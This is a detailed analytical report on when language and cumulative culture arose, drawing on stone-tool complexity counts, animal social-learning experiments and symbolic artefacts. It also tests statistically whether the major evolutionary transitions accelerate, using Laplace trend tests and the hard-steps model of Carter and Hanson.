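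One argument for this view is that hand-axes are hard to learn to make. In experiments by the anthropologist Thomas Morgan and colleagues, modern volunteers learned to make even simple stone flakes better when a teacher could gesture, and better still when the teacher could talk. Another argument comes from the anatomy of the frontal lobe, which contains Broca's area, a region important for producing speech and understanding language. Key notes that new features of the frontal lobe appear in *Homo erectus* after 1.7 Ma, although features like those of *Homo sapiens* appear only after about 770 ka.

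Toolmaking also has a structure somewhat like grammar. *The measurement, evolution, and neural representation of action grammars of human behavior* compares people making copies of Acheulean tools with people making copies of the earlier, simpler Oldowan flakes and cores. Both groups used the same basic actions, but the Acheulean toolmakers combined them in measurably more complex sequences.

These findings only weakly support language at 1.8 Ma. The Acheulean tools in the action study were modelled on examples from about 0.5 Ma, more than a million years after the tradition began. Spoken teaching can also help people learn without being necessary, and modern volunteers are used to learning through words. Key points out that the date of cumulative culture suggests a later origin for complex language than the anatomy does.

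A protolanguage without syntax would also have conveyed only a limited range of messages, so a date near 2 Ma could at most mark the beginning of the transition.

### The late date and its symbolic artefacts

Proposals for the most recent dates rely on objects that seem to have carried meaning. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, people engraved regular patterns on pieces of ochre about 77,000 years ago, and people at two nearby sites engraved ostrich eggshells. Pierced shells and prepared pigments come from the same broad period. Miyagawa and colleagues say that such behaviour became routine about 100,000 years ago, and suggest that language triggered it. The archaeologist Richard Klein preferred a later change, about 50,000 years ago, shortly before the first known figurative art.

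Symbolic objects show that people could share conventions, but they don't directly show syntax. People with language may also leave few lasting symbols. In *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, Stibbard-Hawkes (2025) makes this point using present-day African foragers, who move often and make many things from materials that rot. Archaeologists could easily miss most of their symbolic life, even though they have language.

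The delay between 135 and 100 ka is also poor evidence that language triggered the change. The first date is uncertain by 20,000 years each way, and the capacity for language may be far older than both dates. Many archaeologists think modern behaviour developed gradually. Miyagawa and colleagues allow for this, and suggest language might have sped up changes already under way.

A broader survey of the archaeological record gives intermediate dates. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, listed 103 Palaeolithic innovations, from stone hammers to eyed needles, and looked for the simplest method that would be enough to pass each one on to the next generation. These methods ranged from watching at a distance to having an expert slow down, guide the learner's hands or explain. They conclude that people could explain things effectively,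 perhaps with a mixture of gestures and words, by at least 600 ka. They place the crucial change towards modern language between 200 and 100 ka.

These conclusions depend heavily on judgement. The two researchers scored the innovations themselves, then consulted one to three specialists on each and changed about 12% of the scores. They also tested whether innovations that preserve badly tend to have later dates, and found no significant link. But that test covers only innovations that archaeologists have found, so it can't detect early ones that left no trace.

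### Counting the steps in stone tools

The main evidence for when cumulative culture began comes from *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity* (Paige and Perreault, 2024), which places its start in the Middle Pleistocene, the period from about 770 to 126 ka. Paige and Perreault reasoned that a method with enough steps would be too hard for one person to invent, so the first tools that needed such methods would show that people were building on the work of earlier generations.

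Paige and Perreault (2023), in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, listed 33 toolmaking techniques, such as striking with a hard hammer, rotating the stone, heating it so that it flakes more easily, and grinding its edge. They then read published descriptions of tools from 100 archaeological sites and used a written codebook to decide which techniques were present. Each technique counts once, however often the toolmaker repeated it, so the total measures the variety of techniques used.

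For comparison, they needed to know how complex tools can become without cumulative culture. One baseline came from other primates. Chimpanzees in Ivory Coast crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil, which counts as two steps. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle in the Republic of Congo make brush-tipped sticks to fish for termites, which takes up to six. Other baselines came from modern people with no experience of toolmaking, and from an experiment in which a knapper chose at random where to strike. The random method sometimes produced objects that looked like hand-axes or carefully prepared cores. By Paige's count, its longest sequence had five steps.

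ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that tools from 3.3 to 1.8 Ma took 1 to 6 steps to make, which is within the baselines. Tools from 1.8 Ma to 600 ka took 4 to 7 steps, slightly above the baselines at most, and later tools took 5 to 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors depended on cumulative culture by at least 600 ka.

The date depends on how much complexity counts as evidence of cumulative culture. Paige's thesis used much the same method two years earlier and concluded that cumulative culture was probably developing before 2 Ma. Toolmakers at Nyabusosi in Uganda were using seven steps at about 1.8 Ma, one more than the termite-fishing chimpanzees. If that one extra step is enough evidence, cumulative culture is three times as old. The 2024 paper instead requires tools to be significantly more complex than the baselines,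 which seems safer because steps can only be counted roughly from published descriptions.

The sample is also uneven. It has nothing from Asia, South America or West Africa, and archaeologists tend to describe a site's most sophisticated tools in the most detail. In the thesis, only 12 sequences were older than about 770 ka, compared with 28 between then and 12 ka, and a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually complex tool. Sample size can't explain the whole increase, however, because the median also doubled, from 5 steps to 10.

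Other evidence from the same period fits a date near 600 ka. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* describes two developments of the Middle Pleistocene, the Levallois technique and composite tools. In the Levallois technique, a toolmaker removes some flakes only to prepare the stone for others, then strikes off the finished tool with a single blow. In composite tools, a stone blade may be attached to a handle with an adhesive, which can require careful heating to make. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people could hardly learn to make composite tools just by watching, and places the earliest cumulative culture between 750 and 125 ka.

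The case for a much earlier date rests mostly on how long the oldest traditions lasted. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest that people ever forgot how to make tools. But the record would look just as continuous if each generation could easily reinvent them. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* argues that individuals could have invented the early tools on their own, even if seeing others use them encouraged people to try.

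Stone tools can therefore give only the latest possible date for the start of cumulative culture. People may have built up knowledge of plants, hunting or woodworking long before it showed in their stone tools. Vaesen, Houkes and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is Human Culture Cumulative?* that there was not enough evidence to test properly whether human culture accumulates improvements at all. The step counts now provide some of that evidence, but a procedure can get longer without improving.

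### Bumblebees, chimpanzees and the meaning of "cumulative"

Two experiments published in 2024 cast doubt on the idea that only humans can learn from others what they could not invent alone. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Alice Bridges and colleagues built a box that released sugar water only if a bee pushed a blue tab aside and then pushed a red one. Bees that had access to the box for up to 24 days without a demonstrator never opened it. The experimenters trained some bees as demonstrators by temporarily adding a reward for the first step. Five of the 15 bees that foraged beside a demonstrator learned the whole sequence without ever receiving the extra reward.

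Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a similar study at a sanctuary in Zambia, reported in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and close it. None of 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one animal in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill.

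The experiments are good evidence that bees and chimpanzees can learn a difficult skill socially. They are weaker evidence of cumulative culture, because humans designed the solutions and trained the first demonstrators, and no animal improved on what it had learned. Failure to find a solution alone within a few weeks or months also doesn't prove that no bee or chimpanzee ever could. Claudio Tennie and colleagues, who argue that cumulative culture is unique to humans, use the term "zone of latent solutions" for the behaviours an individual could in principle invent alone. The limits of that zone are hard to establish by experiment.

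Part of the dispute is about how to define cumulative culture. Paige uses two definitions that Alex Mesoudi and Alex Thornton proposed in 2018. The core definition requires only that animals improve a behaviour and pass on the improvement, which some animals do when they refine their migration routes over generations. The extended definition also requires behaviours with many steps that depend on one another, traditions that branch apart, and new combinations of ideas from different traditions. Only humans clearly meet the extended definition. Paige thinks the termite-fishing chimpanzees may meet part of it, because their toolmaking seems to have built up many such steps. Few of them ever master the full procedure, and none do so before the age of about four.

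In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman accept that other animals have cumulative culture, but argue that only human culture has no apparent limit on what it can come to include. This matches Szathmáry's distinction between limited and unlimited heredity. If they are right, the important date for a list of major transitions would be when culture became open-ended, not when it began to accumulate.

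The animal evidence also affects the 600 ka date. Paige and Perreault use chimpanzee tools as a baseline for what is possible without cumulative culture. If termite fishing is itself a product of cumulative culture, that baseline is too high. The random-flaking baseline of five steps would remain, and some toolmakers had exceeded it by 1.8 Ma.

### Which date to use, and how much it matters

The most consistent date for language is 135 ka if the earlier transitions are dated by last common ancestors. This is approximately when the deepest split among living speakers occurred and, like the date of LECA, it depends on which lineages survived. If Neanderthals were still alive and could talk, the same method would date the capacity for language to 500 ka or earlier. The best available date for dependence on cumulative culture is 600 ka.

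The choice hardly affects the interval before language. The table gives this interval from two earlier events, the first eusocial insects at 150 Ma and the origin of animals at 750 Ma, but only the origin of animals applies to the human lineage.

| Date chosen | Basis | Interval since eusocial insects | Interval since animals | Time from then until now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Ma | Oldest proposals for protolanguage or cumulative culture | 148 million years | 748 million years | 2,000,000 years |
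| 600 ka | Complex stone tools | 149.4 million years | 749.4 million years | 600,000 years |
| 135 ka | Deepest split among living people | 149.9 million years | 749.9 million years | 135,000 years |
| 100 ka | Routine symbolic behaviour | 149.9 million years | 749.9 million years | 100,000 years |

Dating language to 2 Ma instead of 100 ka shortens the interval between the first eusocial insects and language by about 1%. The date for animals could be wrong by 100 million years, which is more than fifty times the difference between those two dates for language.

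The interval after language, by contrast, depends heavily on the date chosen for language. Moving that date from 100 ka to 2 Ma lengthens the interval from language to the present by a factor of 20. If the interval ends with writing instead, at about 5 ka, it grows from 95,000 years to nearly 2 million, a factor of 21. The apparent speed-up changes just as much. The interval between eusocial insects and language is about 74 times as long as the time since language if language dates to 2 Ma, and about 1,500 times as long if it dates to 100 ka.

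## Do the intervals shrink? Testing the dated lists

The claim that the major transitions accelerate has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, transitions became more frequent over time, although an occasional late interval may have been long. In the strong version, each interval was shorter than the one before by a roughly constant factor. Intervals of 900, 700, 800, 400, 500 and 300 million years would support the weak version but not the strong one. The calculations below are this report's own unless a source is cited.

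### One table of intervals

Life needed water, and *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) places the first oceans between 4.4 and 4.2 Ga. The table starts at 4.4 Ga because LUCA probably lived around 4.2 Ga. The three earliest transitions have placeholder dates 50 million years apart. Sex has the same date as LECA, and multicellularity has the date of the first animals. The column for the human line omits plastids and eusocial insects.

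| Transition | Date (Ma) | Interval before it, 1995 list | Interval before it, 2015 list | Interval before it, human line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocells | 4,350 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chromosomes | 4,300 | 50 | Part of protocells | 50 |
| Genetic code | 4,250 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Eukaryotic cells (LECA) | 1,750 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Sex | 1,750 | 0 | Part of eukaryotic cells | 0 |
| Plastids | 1,600 | Part of eukaryotic cells | 150 | – |
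| Multicellularity (animals) | 750 | 1,000 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Eusocial insects | 150 | 600 | 600 | – |
| Language | 0.135 | 150 | 150 | 750 |

The intervals are in millions of years, and the first starts at 4,400 Ma. The intervals do not shrink throughout any of the three lists, because each list has a few very short intervals followed by one of 2,500 million years. After that, the intervals shrink in the human line and the 1995 list if sex and the eukaryotic cell count as one event. They do not in the 2015 list, because plastids came so soon after LECA.

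An older set of dates shows a similar pattern. McCabe and Lucas (2011), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy*, date the transitions on the 1995 list, except eusocial colonies, starting from 4.0 Ga. Their intervals are 200, 200, 100, 1,600, 400, 300 and 1,200 million years, so the last interval, which ends with language, is four times as long as the one before it.

### The Laplace test

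If transitions happened at a constant rate, their dates should be spread evenly over the period studied, with an average near its midpoint. If the rate rose, the dates should cluster towards the end and the average should be later. The Laplace test measures how far the average is from the midpoint, compared with how far it would usually differ by chance.

A date chosen at random from a window of length *T* is *T*/2 on average, with a variance of *T*²/12. The average of *n* independent dates has a standard deviation of *T*/√(12*n*). The test statistic is therefore

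*U* = (mean event time − *T*/2) / (*T*/√(12*n*)),

where event times count forward from the start of the window. Lindqvist (2015), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis Slides 16*, works through the example of a machine that fails at times 5, 12 and 17 in a window of 20. The mean is 11.3, the midpoint is 10 and the standard deviation is 3.3, so *U* is 0.4. With a constant rate, *U* exceeds 1.645 only about 5% of the time, and this is the usual threshold for someone looking only for acceleration. A value below −1.645 would be equally good evidence of a slowdown.

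Engineers developed much of this theory for machine failures, but it applies to any series of events. The University of Oslo Natural History Museum's *Point events* (2020), a help page for the statistics program Past, lists the branching of evolutionary lineages as one use. The bell curve behind the 1.645 threshold is only an approximation, but Kvaløy and Lindqvist (1998) report in *TTT-based tests for trend in repairable systems data* that the approximation works well with as few as three events.

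Language needs special treatment because only language users can ask whether the transitions accelerate, so the window could not have closed before language arrived. When an event closes the window, its position at the end is guaranteed and is not evidence of a trend. Lindqvist's rule for this case is to leave the closing event out of *n* and test only the earlier ones.

The seven remaining events on the 1995 list occurred 50, 100, 150, 2,650, 2,650, 3,650 and 4,250 million years after the window opened. Their mean is 1,929 million years and the midpoint is 2,200. The standard deviation is 4,400/√84, or 480, so *U* is −0.57. The events come slightly earlier than expected at a constant rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

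The 2015 list gives +0.11, almost exactly the value expected at a constant rate. The human line gives −1.27, and McCabe and Lucas's dates for nearly the same events give −1.24. None of these lists shows any sign of acceleration over the whole history of life.

### What happens if the clock starts at LUCA

Starting the window at LUCA removes the three earliest transitions from the 1995 list. The remaining four fall at 2,450, 2,450, 3,450 and 4,050 million years into a window of 4,200 million years. Their mean is 3,100 and the midpoint is 2,100, so *U* rises to +1.65. The exact chance of a value this high with four events is 5.0%, almost exactly at the threshold.

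The next table compares the two starting points and shows the effect of dating multicellularity to 1,635 Ma, the age of *Qingshania*, the oldest known multicellular eukaryote. The last column gives the chance of a *U* at least as high as the LUCA value if the rate was constant.

| List | *U* from 4.4 Ga | *U* from LUCA | Chance at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 list, animals | −0.57 | +1.65 | 5% |
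| 1995 list, *Qingshania* | −0.83 | +1.28 | 10% |
| 2015 list, animals | +0.11 | +1.71 | 4% |
| 2015 list, *Qingshania* | −0.17 | +1.35 | 9% |
| Human line, animals | −1.27 | +0.98 | 17% |

Only the 1995 and 2015 lists with animals come near or pass the threshold, and both mix the human-line rule with the first-origin rule. The lists that follow a single rule give chances of 9%, 10% and 17%.

Starting the list at LUCA removes the main evidence against acceleration, because it leaves out the three transitions before LUCA, which were early, certainly happened, and meet the criterion for inclusion. Starting there is still defensible, since LUCA is the earliest event that molecular clocks can date.

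Choosing the start after seeing the dates also biases the test. Suppose four events follow the start at a constant rate, dividing the window into five gaps, and the analyst has picked a start for which the first gap is the longest. *U* will then average about +1.1 instead of 0, and roughly one test in five will pass a threshold that only one in twenty should pass. The interval after LUCA is the longest on every list, so the LUCA result is weaker evidence for anyone who already knows the dates.

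A second test shows how much the result depends on the start of the window. Lindqvist describes the Military Handbook test, which sums 2 ln(*T*/*t*) over all events, where *t* is the time since the window opened. At a constant rate, the total averages 2*n*. A larger total indicates a slowdown, and a smaller one acceleration.

The 1995 list shows a significant slowdown when measured from 4.4 Ga: the total is 25.8 against an expected 14, and only 5% of constant-rate series would exceed 23.7. Measured from LUCA, it shows a significant acceleration, with a total of 2.6 against an expected 8, where only 5% would fall below 2.7. The slowdown is fragile because the total depends heavily on events near the start, which here have placeholder dates. If the series starts instead at the Moon-forming impact at 4.51 Ga, which Moody and colleagues use as the oldest possible date for LUCA, the total falls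 to 20.9 and is no longer significant.

The result also depends on LUCA's age. *ATP synthase evolution on a cross-braced dated tree of life* estimates that LUCA lived at 4.46 Ga, which would raise *U* for the 1995 list to +1.76. The youngest date in a study it cites, 3.42 Ga, would lower *U* to +1.24. Known clock biases mostly make LUCA look too old, so correcting them would probably weaken the case for acceleration.

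Even the full list would seem to accelerate if the window started early enough. McCabe and Lucas consider 8 Ga as a possible start of habitability in the Galaxy. Starting the window then would change *U* for the 1995 list from −0.57 to +1.75, with the dates of the transitions unchanged.

### The published case for acceleration

The strongest published argument for acceleration uses the individuality criterion. *Applying the Prigogine view of dissipative systems to the major transitions* (De Castro and McShea, 2022) counts levels of nesting, as when bacteria became parts of cells and cells became parts of bodies. It dates the first bacteria to 3.8 Ga, the eukaryotic cell to 1.8 Ga, multicellular organisms to about 1 Ga and colonial animals to 0.48 Ga. The colonial animals are bryozoans, small aquatic animals that live joined together, some specialised for feeding, reproduction or defence.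 The intervals shrink from 2,000 million years to about 800 million and then to about 500 million.

They argue that each new level provides more kinds of parts to combine. Four types of cell arranged in groups of three, for example, allow 64 combinations. A colony can draw on its animals, their cells and their bacteria, so it should reach the next level sooner. They accept that larger organisms reproduce more slowly and have smaller populations, which should delay the next level. They leave it to future quantitative work to determine whether the extra combinations outweigh this delay.

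The Laplace test gives only weak evidence that this series accelerates. The series does not end with language, so the window runs from 3.8 Ga to the present and contains three later events. *U* is +1.27, and a constant rate would produce a value at least this high about 11% of the time. The evidence is weak partly because no higher level has appeared on the list in the last 480 million years, which is almost as long as the interval between the last two events.

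De Castro and McShea acknowledge that four points could form this pattern by chance. They reply that a finer scale, which also counts partial steps such as bacterial colonies with a division of labour, gives nine points and a curve of the same shape. This is useful evidence, but the extra points subdivide the same few levels, so the nine points are not independent.

Earlier work on the finer scale was also more cautious. McShea (2001), in *Three Provocative Patterns in Hierarchical Evolution*, used two extreme readings of the fossil record, found that the intervals shortened in one, and advised scepticism about the data. McShea and Changizi (2003), in *Three puzzles in hierarchical evolution*, reported that the rate rose at least until the early Phanerozoic, after which the trend may have slowed or stopped.

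They also argue that multicellularity and colonies arose repeatedly, and always after a shorter wait than the eukaryotic cell did. This supports the idea that the eukaryotic cell took unusually long to evolve. One slow step near the beginning is enough to produce this pattern, without any continuing acceleration.

De Castro and McShea call the acceleration "unlikely to be altered by new findings". Two years later, Miao and colleagues described *Qingshania*, a fossil that seriously tests this claim. If it was the first multicellular organism, the intervals become 2,000, 165 and 1,155 million years. De Castro and McShea could reply that a simple row of cells is not integrated enough to count. But *Bangiomorpha*, the fossil closest to their date for multicellularity, is also a filament, although it has more specialised cells.

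Other published dates also give shrinking intervals, but in different proportions. *Hierarchical Complexity And The Size Limits Of Life* (2017) puts eukaryotes at about 1.9 Ga and the diversification of multicellular life at about 0.6 Ga. Combined with the same dates for bacteria and bryozoans, these give intervals of 1,900, 1,300 and 120 million years.

The start of the curve is a problem here too. De Castro and McShea note that if the curve always had the same shape, the step from chemistry to the first bacterium should have taken longer than the 2,000 million years that followed. They speculate that life began elsewhere and came to Earth. A simpler explanation is that the acceleration did not extend to the earliest transitions.

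### Is there a constant factor?

Under the strong version, the ratio of each interval to the previous one stays roughly constant. The most favourable series starts at LUCA, treats sex as part of the eukaryotic cell, leaves out plastids and uses animals to date multicellularity. The table shows the effect of changing one of these choices.

| Series from LUCA to language | Intervals (million years) | Ratios |
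|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | 2,450; 1,000; 600; 150 | 0.41; 0.60; 0.25 |
| Plastids added | 2,450; 150; 850; 600; 150 | 0.06; 5.7; 0.71; 0.25 |
| *Qingshania* instead of animals | 2,450; 115; 1,485; 150 | 0.05; 12.9; 0.10 |
| Eusocial insects dropped | 2,450; 1,000; 750 | 0.41; 0.75 |
| Bryozoan colonies instead of insects | 2,450; 1,000; 270; 480 | 0.41; 0.27; 1.8 |
| Merger at 2.2 Ga instead of LECA | 2,000; 1,450; 600; 150 | 0.73; 0.41; 0.25 |

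Adding plastids or using *Qingshania* makes one interval several times longer than the one before it. Without eusocial insects, the intervals still shrink, but much more slowly. Starting every series at 4.4 Ga would add a 200-million-year interval before LUCA, followed by one about ten times as long. Listing sex separately would make the next ratio impossible to calculate, because the interval between LECA and sex is zero.

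In the most favourable series, the four intervals are in descending order, each between a quarter and three fifths as long as the one before. Four random intervals would fall in descending order one time in 24, or about 4% of the time. Someone who tries several versions of the list has a better chance than that of finding one in descending order.

The ratios between the intervals also add little evidence beyond their order. If three random events divide 4,200 million years into four intervals, the intervals, sorted from longest to shortest, average about 2,190, 1,140, 610 and 260 million years. Each is roughly half the one before, even though no law of shrinkage produced them. The most favourable series is close to these averages, so its apparent constant factor is about what one would expect from random intervals that happened to fall in descending order.

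The palaeontologist Jean Chaline and colleagues fitted a constant factor to the histories of smaller groups, namely primates, rodents and North American horses. *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions* reports that in their results the time remaining before a final date shrinks by a factor of about 1.7 from one major event to the next, with very high statistical significance. It warns that the significance means little unless the researchers chose the dates independently of the mathematical analysis.

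Another problem with such fits is their flexibility. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) applies the law to primate events such as the appearance of prosimians at 65 Ma, monkeys at 40 Ma and great apes at 20 Ma. The law has two adjustable numbers, the factor and the final date, and three events are enough to fix both. The most favourable series has only five events, which leaves little to test once the curve has been fitted.

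### Too few events for a strong test

A short series can fail the Laplace test even if it follows the strong version exactly. If the gaps are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the last event closes the window, the three earlier events give a *U* of only 1.53, below the 5% threshold. Perfect halving gives 2.01 with four events before the closing one, and 3.31 with seven.

The test starting from LUCA could therefore miss a real acceleration, particularly if sex and the eukaryotic cell count as one event. The full 1995 list is more informative. If the intervals had halved throughout, *U* would be near 3.3, but it is −0.57. The strong version fails on the full list, though a modest rise in the rate remains possible.

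A better test for trends would not solve this. Bain et al. (1985), in *Tests For An Increasing Trend In The Intensity Of A Poisson Process*, compared several tests on simulated series with rising rates, and Kvaløy and Lindqvist report that the Laplace and Military Handbook tests did best. On the related question of what caused the rise in nesting, *Phylogenetic Tests of Directional Bias in Hierarchical Evolution* also concludes that there are too few major transitions to distinguish rigorously between possible causes. It examines smaller changes instead, such as the difference between *Volvox* and its relative *Gonium*, an alga whose cells are all alike.

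The Laplace test can also miss clusters at both ends of a list, because early and late events cancel out in the average. Engineers call this a bathtub pattern, since new machines and worn-out ones fail most often. The 1995 list looks somewhat like this. For such cases, Kvaløy and Lindqvist recommend the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the whole spread of dates with an even spread. The result for the 1995 list is 2.1, below the 2.49 needed at the 5% level, so even the early cluster is not quite enough to rule out a constant rate.

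All these tests assume that the events are independent, but major transitions are not, since plastids needed a eukaryotic host and insect colonies needed insects. Kvaløy and Lindqvist caution that trend tests of this kind can mislead badly when their assumptions fail. A low probability could therefore mean that one transition made the next possible, rather than that evolution as a whole sped up.

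De Castro and McShea also point out that the pattern depends on the time scale, just as a car's breakdowns may look different by date and by mileage. The obvious alternative to years is generations. They put the difference in generation time between bacteria and vertebrates or termite mounds at four or five orders of magnitude. Measured in generations rather than years, the wait for the eukaryotic cell would be far longer relative to the later intervals, so the acceleration after LUCA would be much stronger. The jump from a short interval before LUCA to a very long one after it would remain, because microbes lived through both.

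### Allowing for uncertain dates

The result from LUCA is so close to the 5% threshold that small dating errors matter. Dating LECA and sex just 10 million years later would bring the chance for the 1995 list below 5%, and Kay and colleagues give LECA a range of 130 million years.

Much larger errors are possible. If LUCA lived between 3.4 and 4.4 Ga, LECA and sex date to between 1.0 and 2.4 Ga, animals arose between 830 and 574 Ma, and eusocial insects between 170 and 100 Ma, then *U* ranges from +0.5 for the combination of dates least favourable to acceleration to +2.4 for the most favourable. This range overstates the uncertainty, because the errors are unlikely to all run in the same direction.

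A fairer method is to run a simulation that draws a date for each transition from its range, discards impossible orders such as plastids before eukaryotes, and calculates *U*. After thousands of draws, the spread of results would show how much the conclusion depends on the dates. The draws for LUCA and LECA should not be fully independent, because one clock error could shift both. The program Past also runs simulations, but it uses them to compare the observed series with 9,999 random ones, according to the Natural History Museum, University of Oslo. This helps when there are few events, but Past treats the dates the user enters as exact.

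Simulation cannot correct a biased range. A list that relies on minimum ages from fossils tends to date transitions too late, which can look like acceleration. For example, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite red algal fossils as firm evidence of sex by 1.2 Ga. Using that date for sex in the 1995 list raises *U*, measured from LUCA, to +1.88 and lowers the chance of a value that high at a constant rate to 3%. The result passes the threshold only because a minimum age has replaced an estimate of when sex began.

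## Improbable steps and the even spacing they predict

The transitions in the dated lists do not speed up over the whole history of life, but each list contains one very long wait, about 2,500 million years, before the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes. The eukaryotic cell may have been so improbable that most planets like Earth never produce one. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter gave a more general argument that evolution on the way to human beings included at least one hard step. The economist Robin Hanson worked out from this argument in 1998 that wherever several hard steps have all succeeded, they should on average be evenly spaced, even if one was a million times less likely than another.

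### Carter's argument

Astronomers expect the Sun to burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years, and people appeared roughly halfway through. Carter thought that this match needed an explanation, and reasoned as follows:

1. The Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics, while the time that evolution usually needs to produce intelligent observers depends on biology. There is no reason for the two times to be similar.
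2. The usual evolutionary time is therefore probably either much shorter or much longer than the Sun's lifetime. A close match would be a coincidence.
3. If it were much shorter, people should have appeared when the Sun was young, and they did not.
4. It is therefore probably much longer, and most planets like Earth never produce observers.
5. On the few planets that do, observers have to appear before the star makes the planet uninhabitable. They will usually find that their evolution took up a large part of the available time, as people on Earth do.

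The last point is a selection effect. No observers arise on planets where evolution runs out of time, so all observers find themselves on a planet where it succeeded, however unlikely that was.

Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, uses a die to explain that an evolutionary step is hard or easy only in relation to the time available. Throwing two sixes in a row takes 42 throws on average. It is easy for someone who has hundreds of throws, but hard for someone who has only twelve, because the chance of success is then about one in four.

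Critics mostly dispute the third point, because it assumes that nothing delayed evolution. Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay. Mills and colleagues answer that geologists can easily think of several, such as the slow build-up of oxygen.

### Why unequal steps look evenly spaced

Suppose that a planet stays habitable for a time *T* and needs two hard steps, one after the other. The first would take 10*T* on average and the second 1,000*T*. Only about one such planet in 20,000 completes both while it is habitable. On those planets, each step takes about a third of *T* on average, even though the second is a hundred times harder, and the last third is left over.

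A very improbable event is about equally likely at any moment in a short window. If a step happens at a constant rate λ, the probability density for a wait of length *s* is λe<sup>−λ*s*</sup>. For a hard step, λ*T* is far below 1, so the exponential factor stays close to 1 and the density is nearly constant throughout the window. The joint density for *n* hard steps at times *t*<sub>1</sub> < *t*<sub>2</sub> < … < *t*<sub>*n*</sub> is then approximately the product λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>…λ<sub>*n*</sub>. The times do not appear in this product, so every set of times in the right order is about equally likely.

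The rates still determine how many planets succeed. That fraction is about λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>…λ<sub>*n*</sub>*T*<sup>*n*</sup>/*n*!. But among the planets that do succeed, the rates cancel out.

The dates of the steps on a successful planet are therefore like *n* points marked at random on a line of length *T* and numbered from left to right. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, including one before the first point and one after the last. The lengths of the pieces all have the same probability distribution, so each piece has an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). The steps fall on average at *T*/(*n* + 1), 2*T*/(*n* + 1), and so on up to *nT*/(*n* + 1). The time left after the last step is on average as long as the time between steps.

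For step number *m* to fall at time *t*, *m* − 1 of the points must lie before *t* and *n* − *m* after it. This gives the density

*f*<sub>*m*</sub>(*t*) = *n*! / ((*m* − 1)! (*n* − *m*)!) × *t*<sup>*m*−1</sup>(*T* − *t*)<sup>*n*−*m*</sup> / *T*<sup>*n*</sup>.

The puzzle page *Five Locks* simulates the effect. Someone has half an hour to crack five locks of very different difficulty, and succeeds in about one in 1,230 attempts. In the successful attempts, the locks take 5, 49, 372, 457 and 460 seconds on average, with about 458 seconds left over. The two easy locks take about as long as they would without a deadline. The two hardest take about the same time, and the middle one is not quite hard enough to take as long.

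Hanson reports in *New Hard Steps Results* that the statistician David Aldous has generalised the equal-spacing result. It also holds when evolution could have taken many branching paths, and when the chance of a step starts at zero and rises steadily, as it would if the step needed two rare events in succession. In the rising case, the steps still take equal times on average, but the time left over is only half as long as a step. The equal spacing is therefore more robust than the link between spacing and the time remaining.

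Suppose the Earth's window opened with the first oceans at 4.4 Ga and will close 1 billion years from now, so that *T* is 5.4 billion years. Four hard steps would then be about 1.1 billion years apart.

| Step | Average time after the window opens | Average date | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,080 million years | 3,320 Ma | 880 million years |
| Second | 2,160 million years | 2,240 Ma | 1,080 million years |
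| Third | 3,240 million years | 1,160 Ma | 1,080 million years |
| Fourth | 4,320 million years | 80 Ma | 880 million years |

The standard deviations are large. Any particular gap has a 14% chance of being shorter than 200 million years and a 16% chance of being longer than 2 billion. The spacing is even only when averaged over many successful planets, and on a single planet it would usually look quite irregular.

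### How many hard steps?

The habitable time that remains should match the typical gap between hard steps, so the number of hard steps is roughly the time evolution took to produce people divided by the time remaining. Carter first assumed that about 5 billion years had passed and 5 billion remained, so he allowed for one hard step, or at most two. His candidates were the genetic code and the last stage in the development of the human brain.

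Later climate models shortened estimates of how long the Earth will support complex life. As the Sun brightens, the planet will become too hot, or its plants will run out of carbon dioxide, long before the Sun runs out of hydrogen. *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* (Watson, 2008) uses a habitable period that began 4 billion years ago and has 1 billion years left, which gives four steps. Carter (2007) assumes that about five sixths of a habitable period of nearly 6 billion years has passed, and settles on five steps, or six if life began on Mars and reached the Earth in meteorites.

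Carter also compared his six steps with the fossil record. The origin of life came first, followed by cyanobacteria at about 3.5 Ga, eukaryotes at perhaps 2.5 Ga, sex at 1.2 Ga, large animals at 0.6 Ga and finally human civilisation. The gaps between the last five range from 0.6 to 1.3 billion years, which is close to what he expected. But 1.2 Ga is only a minimum age for sex. If sex is as old as LECA, eukaryotes and sex may have arisen close together, and the match largely disappears.

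The estimates are also more uncertain than their narrow range suggests. With a start at 4.4 Ga, a remaining time of 0.8 billion years gives between five and six steps, and 1.9 billion years gives about two. Even if the window were known exactly, a single planet provides only one date for the last step. The chance that the last of *n* hard steps would come as early as it did is (4.4/5.4)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 44% for four steps and 6% for fourteen. A single hard step would come this late 19% of the time. The date when people appeared therefore cannot rule out any number of steps from one to fourteen.

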